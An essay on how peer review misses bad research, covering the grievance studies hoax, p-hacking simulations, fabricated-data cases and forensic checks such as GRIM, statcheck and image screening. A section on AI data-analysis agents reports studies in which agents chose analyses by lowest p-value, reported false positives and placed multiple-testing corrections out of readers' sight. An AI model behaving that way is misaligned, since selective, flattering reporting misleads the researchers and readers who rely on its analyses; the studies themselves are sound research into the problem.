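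The hoaxers' learning also took a lot of time. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, estimates from what Lindsay and Pluckrose said about their hours that the three hoaxers together worked about 155 hours a week. Over the ten months they spent writing, that is about 6,700 hours, or more than 900 for each accepted paper. This is close to the 1,000 hours that Leike estimated for a genuine paper at a leading machine learning conference. A model in training learns far less from each score than an author can from a thousand-word review, but it gets far more scores than an author gets reviews.

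### How absurd were the papers?

Schroter and colleagues knew which errors their papers contained because they had inserted them, whereas the hoaxers relied on their own sense of what was ludicrous. Cole, a cognitive scientist, considers this the hoax project's biggest mistake. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* (2021), Cole describes showing 400 adults the hoaxers' summary of an accepted paper, which proposed that bodybuilding should include displays of fat bodies. Only 9.8% called the idea ludicrous, and most agreed with it. This suggests that the absurdity was less obvious than the hoaxers assumed, although public agreement with a one-sentence summary doesn't show that a scholarly argument is sound.

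Cole also found that the papers were milder than the hoaxers' later descriptions of them. The hoaxers said they had proposed training men like dogs, but the dog park paper called the training "purely metaphorical". They said another paper, which was never accepted, would have white students sit in chains on the classroom floor, but it proposed inviting students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and left them free to decline. They also said that one accepted paper reworked a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with feminist terms switched in. Two plagiarism checkers found almost no overlap, and Cole found only a few very general similarities, such as the idea that a movement should avoid half-measures.

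Cole speculates that the hoaxers misremembered their own papers when they wrote about them in a hurry. Revision may also have softened some of the claims. In either case, the reviewers approved a milder text than the version that later appeared in newspapers.

The hoaxers have a stronger case with a paper that proposed including astrology in the science of astronomy. Cole agrees that the proposal is ludicrous. Women's Studies International Forum invited the hoaxers to revise and resubmit the paper, and one reviewer hoped to see it discussed in classrooms. The journal had not accepted it, and the hoaxers chose which comments to quote. David Schieber, who reviewed a different paper in the project, complained that they had quoted him selectively and used his attempt to help authors whose paper was rejected as evidence against his field. Even so, the published comments on the astronomy paper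 show reviewers encouraging its thesis, which should have counted heavily against the paper.

### Invented evidence

Five of the 20 papers reported invented data. Journals accepted three of those five, and the other two were still in progress when the project ended. Journals accepted four of the remaining fifteen papers. This fits Lagerspetz's conclusion that claiming to have data improved a paper's chances, and editors at one accepting journal later said that the false data had influenced them. But with so few papers, a difference at least this large in favor of data would appear by chance about one time in five.

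The evolutionary biologist Carl Bergstrom argued that the hoaxers had misunderstood the purpose of peer review. In his view, reviewers are not there to detect fraud, or even to keep out absurd ideas, and science corrects itself later through replication. The point about fraud is a good defense of the reviewers of the three accepted papers with false data, since reviewers can rarely tell invented data from real data by reading a manuscript. The other three papers that passed peer review were theoretical, so this point doesn't defend their reviewers, who could read the entire argument. Whether reviewers should exclude absurd ideas is more debatable. A journal may reasonably publish a strange argument to provoke discussion, but many readers take publication as a sign that experts found the argument sound.

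Lagerspetz sees the project's end as a sign that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run. The case is weak evidence for that. Outsiders started the inquiry, and they discovered a fake identity. The other accepted papers came to light only because the hoaxers confessed.

### Conclusions about a field and about its judges

Without a comparison to other fields, seven acceptances cannot show that reviewers in gender studies or fat studies are easier to fool. The hoaxers replied that a control group would have required rigorous papers, which take months to produce, but they could have submitted equally bad papers in economics or medicine. They also wrote that peer review works extremely well in most fields, but their project did not test this. The political scientist Yascha Mounk defended them by saying they had only set out to show that such papers could get published, and a few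 acceptances are enough to show that.

Hoaxes and near-hoaxes have also succeeded in technical subjects. SCIgen's nonsense papers were in computing, and Bohannon's was in cancer biology. Lagerspetz mentions the Bogdanoff twins, whose papers appeared in respected physics journals even though many physicists considered the papers meaningless. These cases don't show that all fields are equally vulnerable. Even within the grievance studies project, results differed by field, and Mounk noted that sociology journals had rejected every paper they received.

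The journals that rejected the hoaxers' papers had a higher average impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles) than those that accepted them. Lagerspetz gives the averages as 1.583 and 0.891. The comparison is imperfect because different journals saw different papers, and some saw a draft that had already benefited from another journal's reviews. Bohannon's results allow a cleaner comparison because every journal received essentially the same paper, and the better-established journals again did much better.

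The hoaxers' central claim was that reviewers in these fields approve bad arguments when they like the politics. Mahoney's experiment makes some bias of this kind plausible, because reviewers judged the same procedure more harshly when its results contradicted their views. But the hoaxers chose conclusions they expected reviewers to like and then revised the papers to suit the reviewers, so either the politics or the revisions could explain the acceptances. They did not run a direct test, which would send journals two equally polished versions of the same weak argument with opposite political conclusions.

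## P-hacked results and the analyses reviewers never see

Three of the hoax papers that journals accepted relied on invented data. Researchers can also support a false claim with real, carefully collected data by p-hacking, or reporting only the analysis that worked, and every statement in such a paper may be true.

### The 5% threshold

Suppose researchers give some patients a drug and others a placebo, and the patients on the drug recover two days sooner. Some difference would appear even if the drug were useless, because no two groups of people are exactly alike. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug has no effect. Most fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, which is called a false positive.

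The 5% false-positive rate holds only for a single test chosen in advance. Each test of a useless drug has a 95% chance of a negative result, so the chance that k independent tests are all negative is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20.

Tests on the same people are rarely independent. Patients who sleep better also tend to report less pain, so a test of pain partly repeats a test of sleep. If two outcomes are perfectly correlated, the second test adds nothing and the false positive rate stays at 5%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and tested each outcome and their average. At least one of the three tests gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.

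### Four ordinary choices

The same simulations measured how often a psychologist's everyday decisions can produce false positives. Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, usually with 20 people in each group. They analyzed each sample in every way that a given kind of flexibility allowed and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
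|---|---|
| Outcome: test two measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: if the first test fails, add 10 people per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Adjustment: control for gender or not, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and adjustment | 30.9% |
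| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice looks harmless alone, but together they multiply the number of possible analyses, because a researcher can test every outcome with and without each adjustment, for each set of conditions and at both sample sizes. A stricter threshold reduces the problem, but with all four kinds of flexibility, 21.5% of the samples still gave a p-value below 0.01. Checking frequently produces more false positives than adding people once. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after each addition, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

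The 61% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility and reports a significant result whenever one turns up. The publishing rules of the time allowed this, but the figure doesn't measure how often psychologists did it.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to get a statistically significant result for an impossible claim. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track that came with Windows 7, then gave their dates of birth. When the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

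They gave the full account later in the same article. They had recruited 34 students and played a children's song to some of them. They had analyzed the data after roughly every 10 participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had asked participants about a dozen questions, including their political orientation, the square root of 100 and their mother's age. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

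### Why expertise doesn't help

A referee who read the short version would have found a randomized experiment, a standard statistical method and a significant result. The third song and the other questions were left out, so even a professor of statistics could not have discovered them. Adding referees doesn't help either, since they all get the same manuscript. By contrast, the biased randomization that many of the BMJ's reviewers overlooked was described in the text.

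An expert may still suspect p-hacking from the p-values. If an effect is real and a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, only about 26% of significant results will have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Simmons and colleagues reported two song experiments, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.040. Two significant results from studies with that 80% chance would both fall in that range only about 7% of the time. But small studies of real effects produce p-values in that range more often, and a referee who suspects p-hacking still doesn't know which analyses are missing.

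Referees can ask for the analyses a paper leaves out. Simmons and colleagues wanted journals to make authors list every measure and condition, report results with and without adjustments, and say how they decided when to stop collecting data, so that an author who hid something would have to lie. Registered reports go further, because the journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results.

Authors can also adopt the language of a reform without its substance. In a retrospective, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences article that cited their 2011 paper to justify a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one could have biased the result toward a false positive. The 2011 paper had asked for at least 20 people per group and warned that very small samples often mean a researcher stopped when the result looked good.

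P-hacking rarely requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times and found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" at cutoffs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, and a researcher who hopes for an effect can easily come to believe that the cutoff that reveals it is the most sensible.

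Specialists with no particular result to defend also disagree about such choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. An expert judge who asks only whether an analysis is defensible will accept many analyses that conflict with each other.

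False positives can reach print even if nobody searches for them. Suppose 20 laboratories each run one planned test of the same false hypothesis. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result, and if journals prefer such results, that laboratory's paper is the one readers see. Reviewers in the orthopedic experiment showed this preference. Honest authors can therefore fill a literature with false positives, and laboratories whose habits produce more of them may publish more and pass those habits on.

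### Traces in the published record

One sign of selection is the high share of published claims that are statistically significant. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of a large project called SCORE, reports that 89.6% of 3,066 claims from 200 papers were significant. If every hypothesis had been true and every study had had the 80% chance of a significant result that researchers often aim for, the figure would have been about 80%. Some nonsignificant results were probably never published, or became significant after further analysis.

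Another sign is a cluster of results just past the threshold. There is no natural reason for a p-value of 0.049 to be much more common than one of 0.051, so in the absence of selection a chart of many p-values should be smooth there. Brodeur, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023) looked for clusters at each stage of review at the Journal of Human Resources, which publishes economics. de Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, summarize what they found:

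- Papers already had clusters around the 5% and 10% thresholds when authors first submitted them.
- The clusters were larger in papers that editors rejected without review than in papers that they sent to referees.
- Referees were more favorable to papers with significant results.
- Among accepted papers, the first and final versions had similar distributions of p-values.

The second finding supports expert judgment, because editors rejected suspicious papers more often, whether or not they noticed the p-values. After that, refereeing seems to have made little difference in either direction. De Gendre and Salamanca's own analysis supported the study's main claims. But we can't tell from the clusters how much authors reworked their analyses, because p-values just above 0.05 also become rarer when authors don't submit disappointing results.

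Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists said they had looked at their results before deciding whether to stop collecting data. The figure doesn't show how often they did this or whether it changed what they published.

Much happens before the analysis that a referee could rerun. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams' attempts to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in Psychological Science, the journal that had published the song experiment. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

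The hard part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. Much of the flexibility Simmons and colleagues described enters at this stage, so a referee who reran only the final code would miss it. Results may also fail to reproduce because of poor record-keeping or missing files, so these figures do not measure p-hacking.

### Replication and its other explanations

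To find out how many published results are real, researchers repeat the studies with new data. The SCORE project did this for 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 social science journals between 2009 and 2018. The repeat studies found a significant effect in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper counted equally. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeat studies.

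P-hacking would produce this pattern, but so would selective publication. A small study of a modest effect reaches significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect, so if journals favor significant results, published effects will be too large even when every researcher follows a plan. The repeat study may also differ from the original in a way that affects the result. SCORE's researchers cite a 2009 study that used Barack Obama, then the US president, to test political behavior. A team repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president.

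A repeat study can also miss a real effect. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but a study large enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 that reliably has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If many of the true effects are that small, a good share of the failed replications were of real effects that the original papers exaggerated.

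The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Under SCORE's 13 definitions, it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Statistical methods that combined each pair and corrected for bias in the original ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications' effects than to the original ones. Exaggerated effects therefore seem to be more common than false discoveries.

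The 61% in the simulations of Simmons and colleagues assumes that no effect exists. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with, so the 61% alone doesn't show how common false positives are in psychology. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles cited the simulation paper as a reason to think they are common.

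P-hacking does the most damage where researchers test many unlikely ideas. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, and detect a true one 80% of the time. With one planned test each and a 5% false-positive rate, they get 400 correct findings and 25 false ones, so about 6% of their findings are false. If p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 61%, they get 305 false findings, or about 43% of the total. But if 90% of the hypotheses were true, the same p-hacking would make only about 8% of the findings false. The 43% and 8% figures are slightly too high because they assume that p-hacking adds no correct findings.

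### AI systems that analyze data

Researchers now give whole analyses to AI agents, which can write and run code, look at the results and try again. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether these agents p-hack. They simulated about 100 trials of an employment program, each with 2,000 participants, in which the program had no effect on any outcome. They encouraged agents to explore the data and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding".

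Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna. The datasets had nine outcomes, each measured twice. Even 18 independent tests would give at least one false positive only 60% of the time, so at least Sol and Luna must also have varied other things, such as which participants they included or what adjustments they made.

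Most of these agents could have presented significant results more often than they did. Sol, Sonnet and Opus typically reported running more than 300 tests, enough to make a significant result almost certain, but Opus presented one only about half the time.

The individual analyses were statistically sound. Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written for similar trials on fresh data with no effects, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected from the significance threshold. The false positives came from the choice of which analysis to report, and a judge who examined the chosen program line by line would have found nothing wrong with it.

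A second experiment used real data on 410 fast-food restaurants from a famous study of the minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify, and repeated the request on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. Luna could measure employment in four ways and choose whether to adjust for restaurant chain. It chose each option 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the lowest p-value as when it did not. An AI reviewer still judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after a second AI model checked the reviewer's verdicts.

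Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting for significance on the same data. In one run, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It sometimes recognized the famous study, but it behaved much the same when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so its behavior depended on the task.

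Several other experiments varied the instructions:

- Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets with four older models. Depending on the dataset, agents told to hunt for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible.
- Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for results that supported a hypothesis about immigration. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates themselves hardly changed.
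- *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with assigned political views reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration. Gunsilius and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna.

Newer models may thus be harder to sway with an assigned ideology, but Luna, which ignored the assigned views, still found something significant almost every time it was asked for a compelling finding. Human authors face similar pressure because they need a result that someone will want to read. In all these experiments the pressure came from the prompt, so they don't show whether training on expert grades would strengthen the habit, though an expert who gave higher marks to clear, significant findings would be rewarding it.

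AI can also help a human researcher p-hack. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that researchers who use a language model to label their data can change the prompt or settings until the labels give the result they want. The researchers can then leave the discarded prompts out of their paper.

Agents often mention their other tests, but seldom at the start of the report, where a busy reader would look. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and Luna corrected 58%. But the corrected p-value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the model. The corrections were also unreliable, because the agents counted only the tests they had run and not the others they would have tried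 if the data had been different.

An agent's search, unlike a human author's, usually leaves a record. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 57% of the runs in which the agent was instructed to p-hack and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Having the transcript is an advantage over reading only the final report, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

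Researchers can also rerun an agent's decisions, which they cannot do with a human author's. Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on hundreds of subsets of each simulated dataset and measured how much more often it chose its original analysis when the result looked good. Correcting for that tendency cut its false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But in simulated trials where the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a single test chosen in advance.

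## Fabricated data and the checks that exposed it

Unlike p-hackers, who select from real measurements, fabricators invent or alter them. A paper with fabricated data can pass a competent review because referees mainly check whether the methods suit the question, the analysis suits the data and the conclusions follow. All three can be in order even if nobody made the measurements. Fabricators also avoid some objections that honest authors face, since they don't have to report patients who dropped out or an instrument that failed.

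Referees take the data on trust, and some editors defend this. The Lancet once published an entirely fabricated study suggesting that common painkillers protect against oral cancer. In *Fraud*, Gallagher quotes the journal's editor, Richard Horton, responding that peer review is good at finding poorly designed studies but "is not designed to pick up fabricated research". Researchers who study reviewing have taken a similar view. *Scientific misconduct in publishing* describes a review by ETH Zurich researchers of 46 studies on how referees assess manuscripts, none of which treated fabrication as a specific concern.

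Horton's defense doesn't cover every case, because some fabricated papers have faults that a reader can see. In *The integrity of the scientific literature*, Stewart and Feder examined the publications of John Darsee, a cardiologist who had fabricated data. They found that referees, editors and coauthors had often let errors and inconsistencies through.

### Schön's physics papers

Between 2000 and 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported plastics that worked as superconductors or lasers, and molecule-sized transistors. He produced seven articles in November 2001 alone, according to a review in American Scientist (2009) of Eugenie Samuel Reich's book about the case. Referees saw clean graphs that agreed with theory.

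Reviewers asked Schön good questions, such as whether he had checked for certain other effects or measured a particular parameter to confirm that a plastic really was superconducting. Schön would then supply the missing result, and it matched expectations. Reich, quoted in Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön, world class physics fraud, gets last laugh*, writes that the fraud turned journal reviews into "opportunities for additional fabrication". The reviewers of the dog park paper had helped its authors in the same way.

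Science also published Schön's papers more than 25% faster than its average, and at least once its editors broke their own written policy by accepting a paper on a single referee's report. Two Nobel laureates, Philip Anderson and Robert Laughlin, argued that Nature and Science should share the blame if investigators found fraud, according to Times Higher Education's *Top journals tarnished in fallout from alleged physics fraud* (2002). A second referee might well have helped, but more rounds of review would also have given Schön more requests to satisfy.

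Skeptical readers exposed the fraud by noticing that some figures had identical background noise, according to ChemEd X's *Plastic Fantastic*. This noise is the random variation in any real measurement, and two separate experiments would almost never produce the same pattern. Managers at Bell Labs had heard about problems in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping. They set up an investigation the following spring, after learning of the similar figures, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*.

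*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations against Schön and found misconduct in 16. He had reused curves for different materials and plotted mathematical functions in place of measurements. No colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. Schön had deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory, and no working devices were left to test. The committee cleared all his coauthors of misconduct. Physics World reports that Schön admitted mistakes but disagreed with the committee's conclusions and insisted that his papers rested on real observations.

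Many of the reused curves were in different papers, so a referee for one journal might never have seen the matching figure. In the paper on superconductivity in polythiophene, though, identical curves appeared several times within a single figure. A referee could have discovered this by overlaying the curves, but few would have thought to.

### The STAP stem-cell papers

In January 2014 Nature published two papers claiming that stress, such as a brief bath in weak acid, could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. The lead author, Haruko Obokata of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, called the method STAP, for "stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency". Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, RIKEN found misconduct, and Nature retracted both papers that July.

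Reviewers at Cell and Science had already seen the work. A Science reviewer objected to a picture of a gel, in which DNA fragments from several samples travel down parallel lanes. Someone had spliced in a lane, which can make comparisons between lanes misleading. "This figure has been reconstructed," the reviewer wrote, according to Retraction Watch's *Truly extraordinary, simply not credible, suspiciously sharp* (2014). RIKEN's investigators concluded that this was probably the lane that later appeared in Nature. Obokata told them she had not considered the reviewer's comments carefully.

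In this case, an expert correctly described the flaw before publication, but the picture still reached print. Journals do not normally send their reports to other journals, so a warning at one journal protects only that journal. If each journal's referees have a 70% chance of noticing a doctored figure, an author willing to try three journals has a 66% chance that the referees at at least one of them will miss it.

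### Two data sets in a paper about dishonesty

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that people lie less on a form if they sign an honesty pledge at the top instead of the bottom. One of their three studies was a field experiment with customers of an auto insurance company. The data became public only in 2020, after a team that included the original authors tried to replicate the work.

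In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who ran the song experiment, reported on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The customers' mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, whereas most real drivers cover a moderate distance and few drive very far. The journal retracted the article.

*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) does not identify with certainty who fabricated the insurance data, but it rules out Ariely's four coauthors. All five agree that Ariely, who supervised the experiment, provided the data, and e-mails and file records show that it came from his computer. Ariely has denied fabricating it.

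The same post presents evidence that a different person tampered with another of the three studies. In that laboratory experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. According to the post, Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analyzing these data. Gino has denied committing fraud.

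The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, except for eight rows that were duplicated or out of sequence. Those eight rows were among the most extreme in their groups, and all favored the hypothesis. The file also contained a hidden list of the order in which Excel calculates its formulas, which does not change when someone moves a row. Participant 7, for example, appeared in the group that signed at the bottom, but the hidden list placed that row between participants 3 and 10, who were in the control group, which signed nothing. Simonsohn and colleagues infer that someone moved the row by hand. One of the other moves would not have changed the results, and they allow that it may have been a mistake or that they may have misread the list.

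The referees in 2012 had access only to a few averages and some very small p-values. Even a printout of the laboratory data would not have included the hidden list.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some tests need only the published paper. The simplest is GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test*. It works because whole-number answers can produce only certain averages.

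Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The 28 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of ratings gives 5.19. With 28 ratings, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. An invented mean therefore has about a 28% chance of passing this check, and three invented means have about a 2% chance of all passing.

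The test loses its power as samples grow. With 100 or more people, whole-number answers can produce every two-decimal mean. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that the test can also raise false alarms. If each of the 28 people had answered three questions and the reported mean covered all 84 answers, a total of 436 would give a mean that rounds to 5.19, the value that seemed impossible. One critic used GRIM on experiments about whether men can smell women's sexual arousal and flagged several means as impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

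In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers could apply the method to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. About half of those had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They requested 21 of the data sets and received nine, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. It is hard to believe that fraud was that common, and *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such tests, attributes most impossible means to carelessness. A cluster of them is more worrying. *Statistical heartburn* applied several such tests to four articles about pizza from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab and found gross inconsistencies without access to the data.

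A second tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values. Psychologists usually report a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size, next to each p-value, and the p-value can be calculated from the other two. If an article reports a t statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and gives a p-value below 0.05, statcheck flags it, because the correct value is about 0.08. The program allows for rounding. With the same degrees of freedom, a t of 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, but the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which would be significant, so statcheck accepts "below 0.05".

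Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on about 258,000 results. Half of the articles had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and in one in eight articles the mismatch changed whether a result was significant. Mismatches were more common among results reported as significant, which may mean that authors check disappointing results more carefully, or that some round in their own favor. Statcheck detected only about two-thirds of the results found by a manual search, mainly because it skips tables and unusual formats.

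Referees could have done either calculation, since they had all the numbers. But both tests detect only numbers that are inconsistent with each other. They would miss a fabricator who types invented answers into a spreadsheet and calculates the statistics with ordinary software, because every mean and p-value would be consistent.

### Duplicated images

Biologists often publish photographs as evidence, such as images of Western blots, in which dark bands show which proteins a sample contains. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers that mentioned Western blots, from 40 journals. Bik checked every paper by eye for images that appeared twice but supposedly came from different experiments, and Casadevall and Fang had to agree on each case. They found such duplicates in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

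Intent is hard to judge from an image. In 230 of the papers, the same image appeared twice, which could easily be an accident. Accidents are less likely to explain the 356 papers in which one copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, or the 196 in which someone had altered part of an image, for example by copying individual bands. Bik and colleagues did not count spliced lanes like the one in the STAP paper, because a splice alone does not prove that the data are wrong.

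All 782 papers had passed peer review with visible duplicates, so Horton's defense does not cover them. Nobody knows how many duplicates referees caught before publication, so the 3.8% does not measure how often they miss them. The rates at individual journals suggest that looking for duplicates helps. The rate was 0.3% at the Journal of Cell Biology, which inspected the images in all its manuscripts before publication, and 12.4% at the International Journal of Oncology. Authors who knew about the inspections may also have prepared their figures more carefully or sent doubtful ones elsewhere.

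The true share of affected papers is probably higher than 3.8%, because Bik and colleagues compared images only within each paper and could not tell how many they had missed. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* summarizes later studies of other samples, which found rates from 6% to more than 25%, and itself found problems in 40% of papers on one type of brain hemorrhage. Publishers, including the American Society for Microbiology, have begun to screen images with software, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*.

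### One examiner, with and without patient records

Between February 2017 and March 2020, John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, checked all 526 randomized trials submitted to it. For 153 of them he also had the individual patient records, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that he found false data in 67 of those 153 trials (44%) and in six of the 373 trials without records (2%).

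Carlisle's count of false data included copied figures, impossible values, repeated blocks of data and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called trials "zombies" if he thought their flaws were so serious that a journal would have had to retract them. He classed 26% of the trials with records as zombies, compared with 1% of those without.

The records gave Carlisle much more to examine. A typical manuscript summarized about five patient characteristics at the start of the trial, such as age and weight, while the typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. He could seldom tell whether a single number was true, but he could look for patterns. He colored cells that had the same value, sorted the rows in different ways and checked whether sequences of numbers recurred. In one trial the journal had already published, sorting the 536 patients by age, height and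 weight revealed several copied blocks.

Extra time does not explain the difference. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with records (*Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, 2020), less than referees typically spend on a first review. But he was unusually skilled at this work, and an ordinary referee with the same spreadsheets would probably have found less.

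The 44% and 2% figures are hard to compare because Carlisle did not request records at random. At first he asked for them only when something made him suspicious, such as an author's earlier work or an implausible result. From early 2019 the journal routinely asked for them for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Trials with records may therefore have contained more false data to begin with.

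Carlisle's counts by country allow a fairer comparison of all trials from those seven countries, with or without records, before and after the policy changed in March 2019.

| Trials from the seven countries | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
| Supplied patient records | 13 (7%) | 108 (86%) |
| False data found | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |
| Judged to be zombies | 8 (4%) | 34 (27%) |

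Trials before 2019 probably contained about as much false data as later ones, but Carlisle could not see most of it. Carlisle's choice of which trials to investigate cannot explain the increase, because the table counts all the trials from these countries. The trials themselves are unlikely to have become that much worse in so short a time.

Another possible explanation is that Carlisle's judgment changed. He knew where each trial came from, and he asks in the paper whether his expectations about China and Egypt affected his findings. He also admits that he might have judged some of the zombies less harshly if other authors had submitted them. Ioannidis points out that no second examiner checked Carlisle's classifications. Repeated blocks of data and impossible values are fairly objective, so Carlisle's judgment probably affected the number of zombies more than the number of trials with false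 data.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for another way to recognize the worst trials. They studied 209 of the later submissions, including 35 that the journal's checks had classified as bad enough to retract. Each of the 35 came from a single hospital or research center, and they tended to have fewer authors, but nothing in the manuscripts or public registrations reliably distinguished them from the rest. All 35 had supplied patient records, but this is partly circular because the study relied on Carlisle's classifications, and a bad trial without records would probably have been classified as good.

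Screening manuscripts first and requesting records only for suspicious ones would not work well either. Carlisle calculated how likely randomization was to produce the patient characteristics in each manuscript. The result was unremarkable for 84% of the trials with false data.

Checking patient records did not expose all false data, and Carlisle sometimes found it only on a second or third look at a spreadsheet. He had spent hours editing one provisionally accepted trial before he noticed, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated in one of the groups. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

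Over nine months in 2023 and 2024, Anaesthesia requested records for nearly every trial it sent to referees, without selecting trials by suspicion or country. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that researchers supplied them for 59 of 68 trials. Researchers from six trials then reported their own mistakes, although the journal had asked only for data and code. Bramley did not check the records for false data, so there is still no estimate comparable to Carlisle's 44% from an unselected group of trials.

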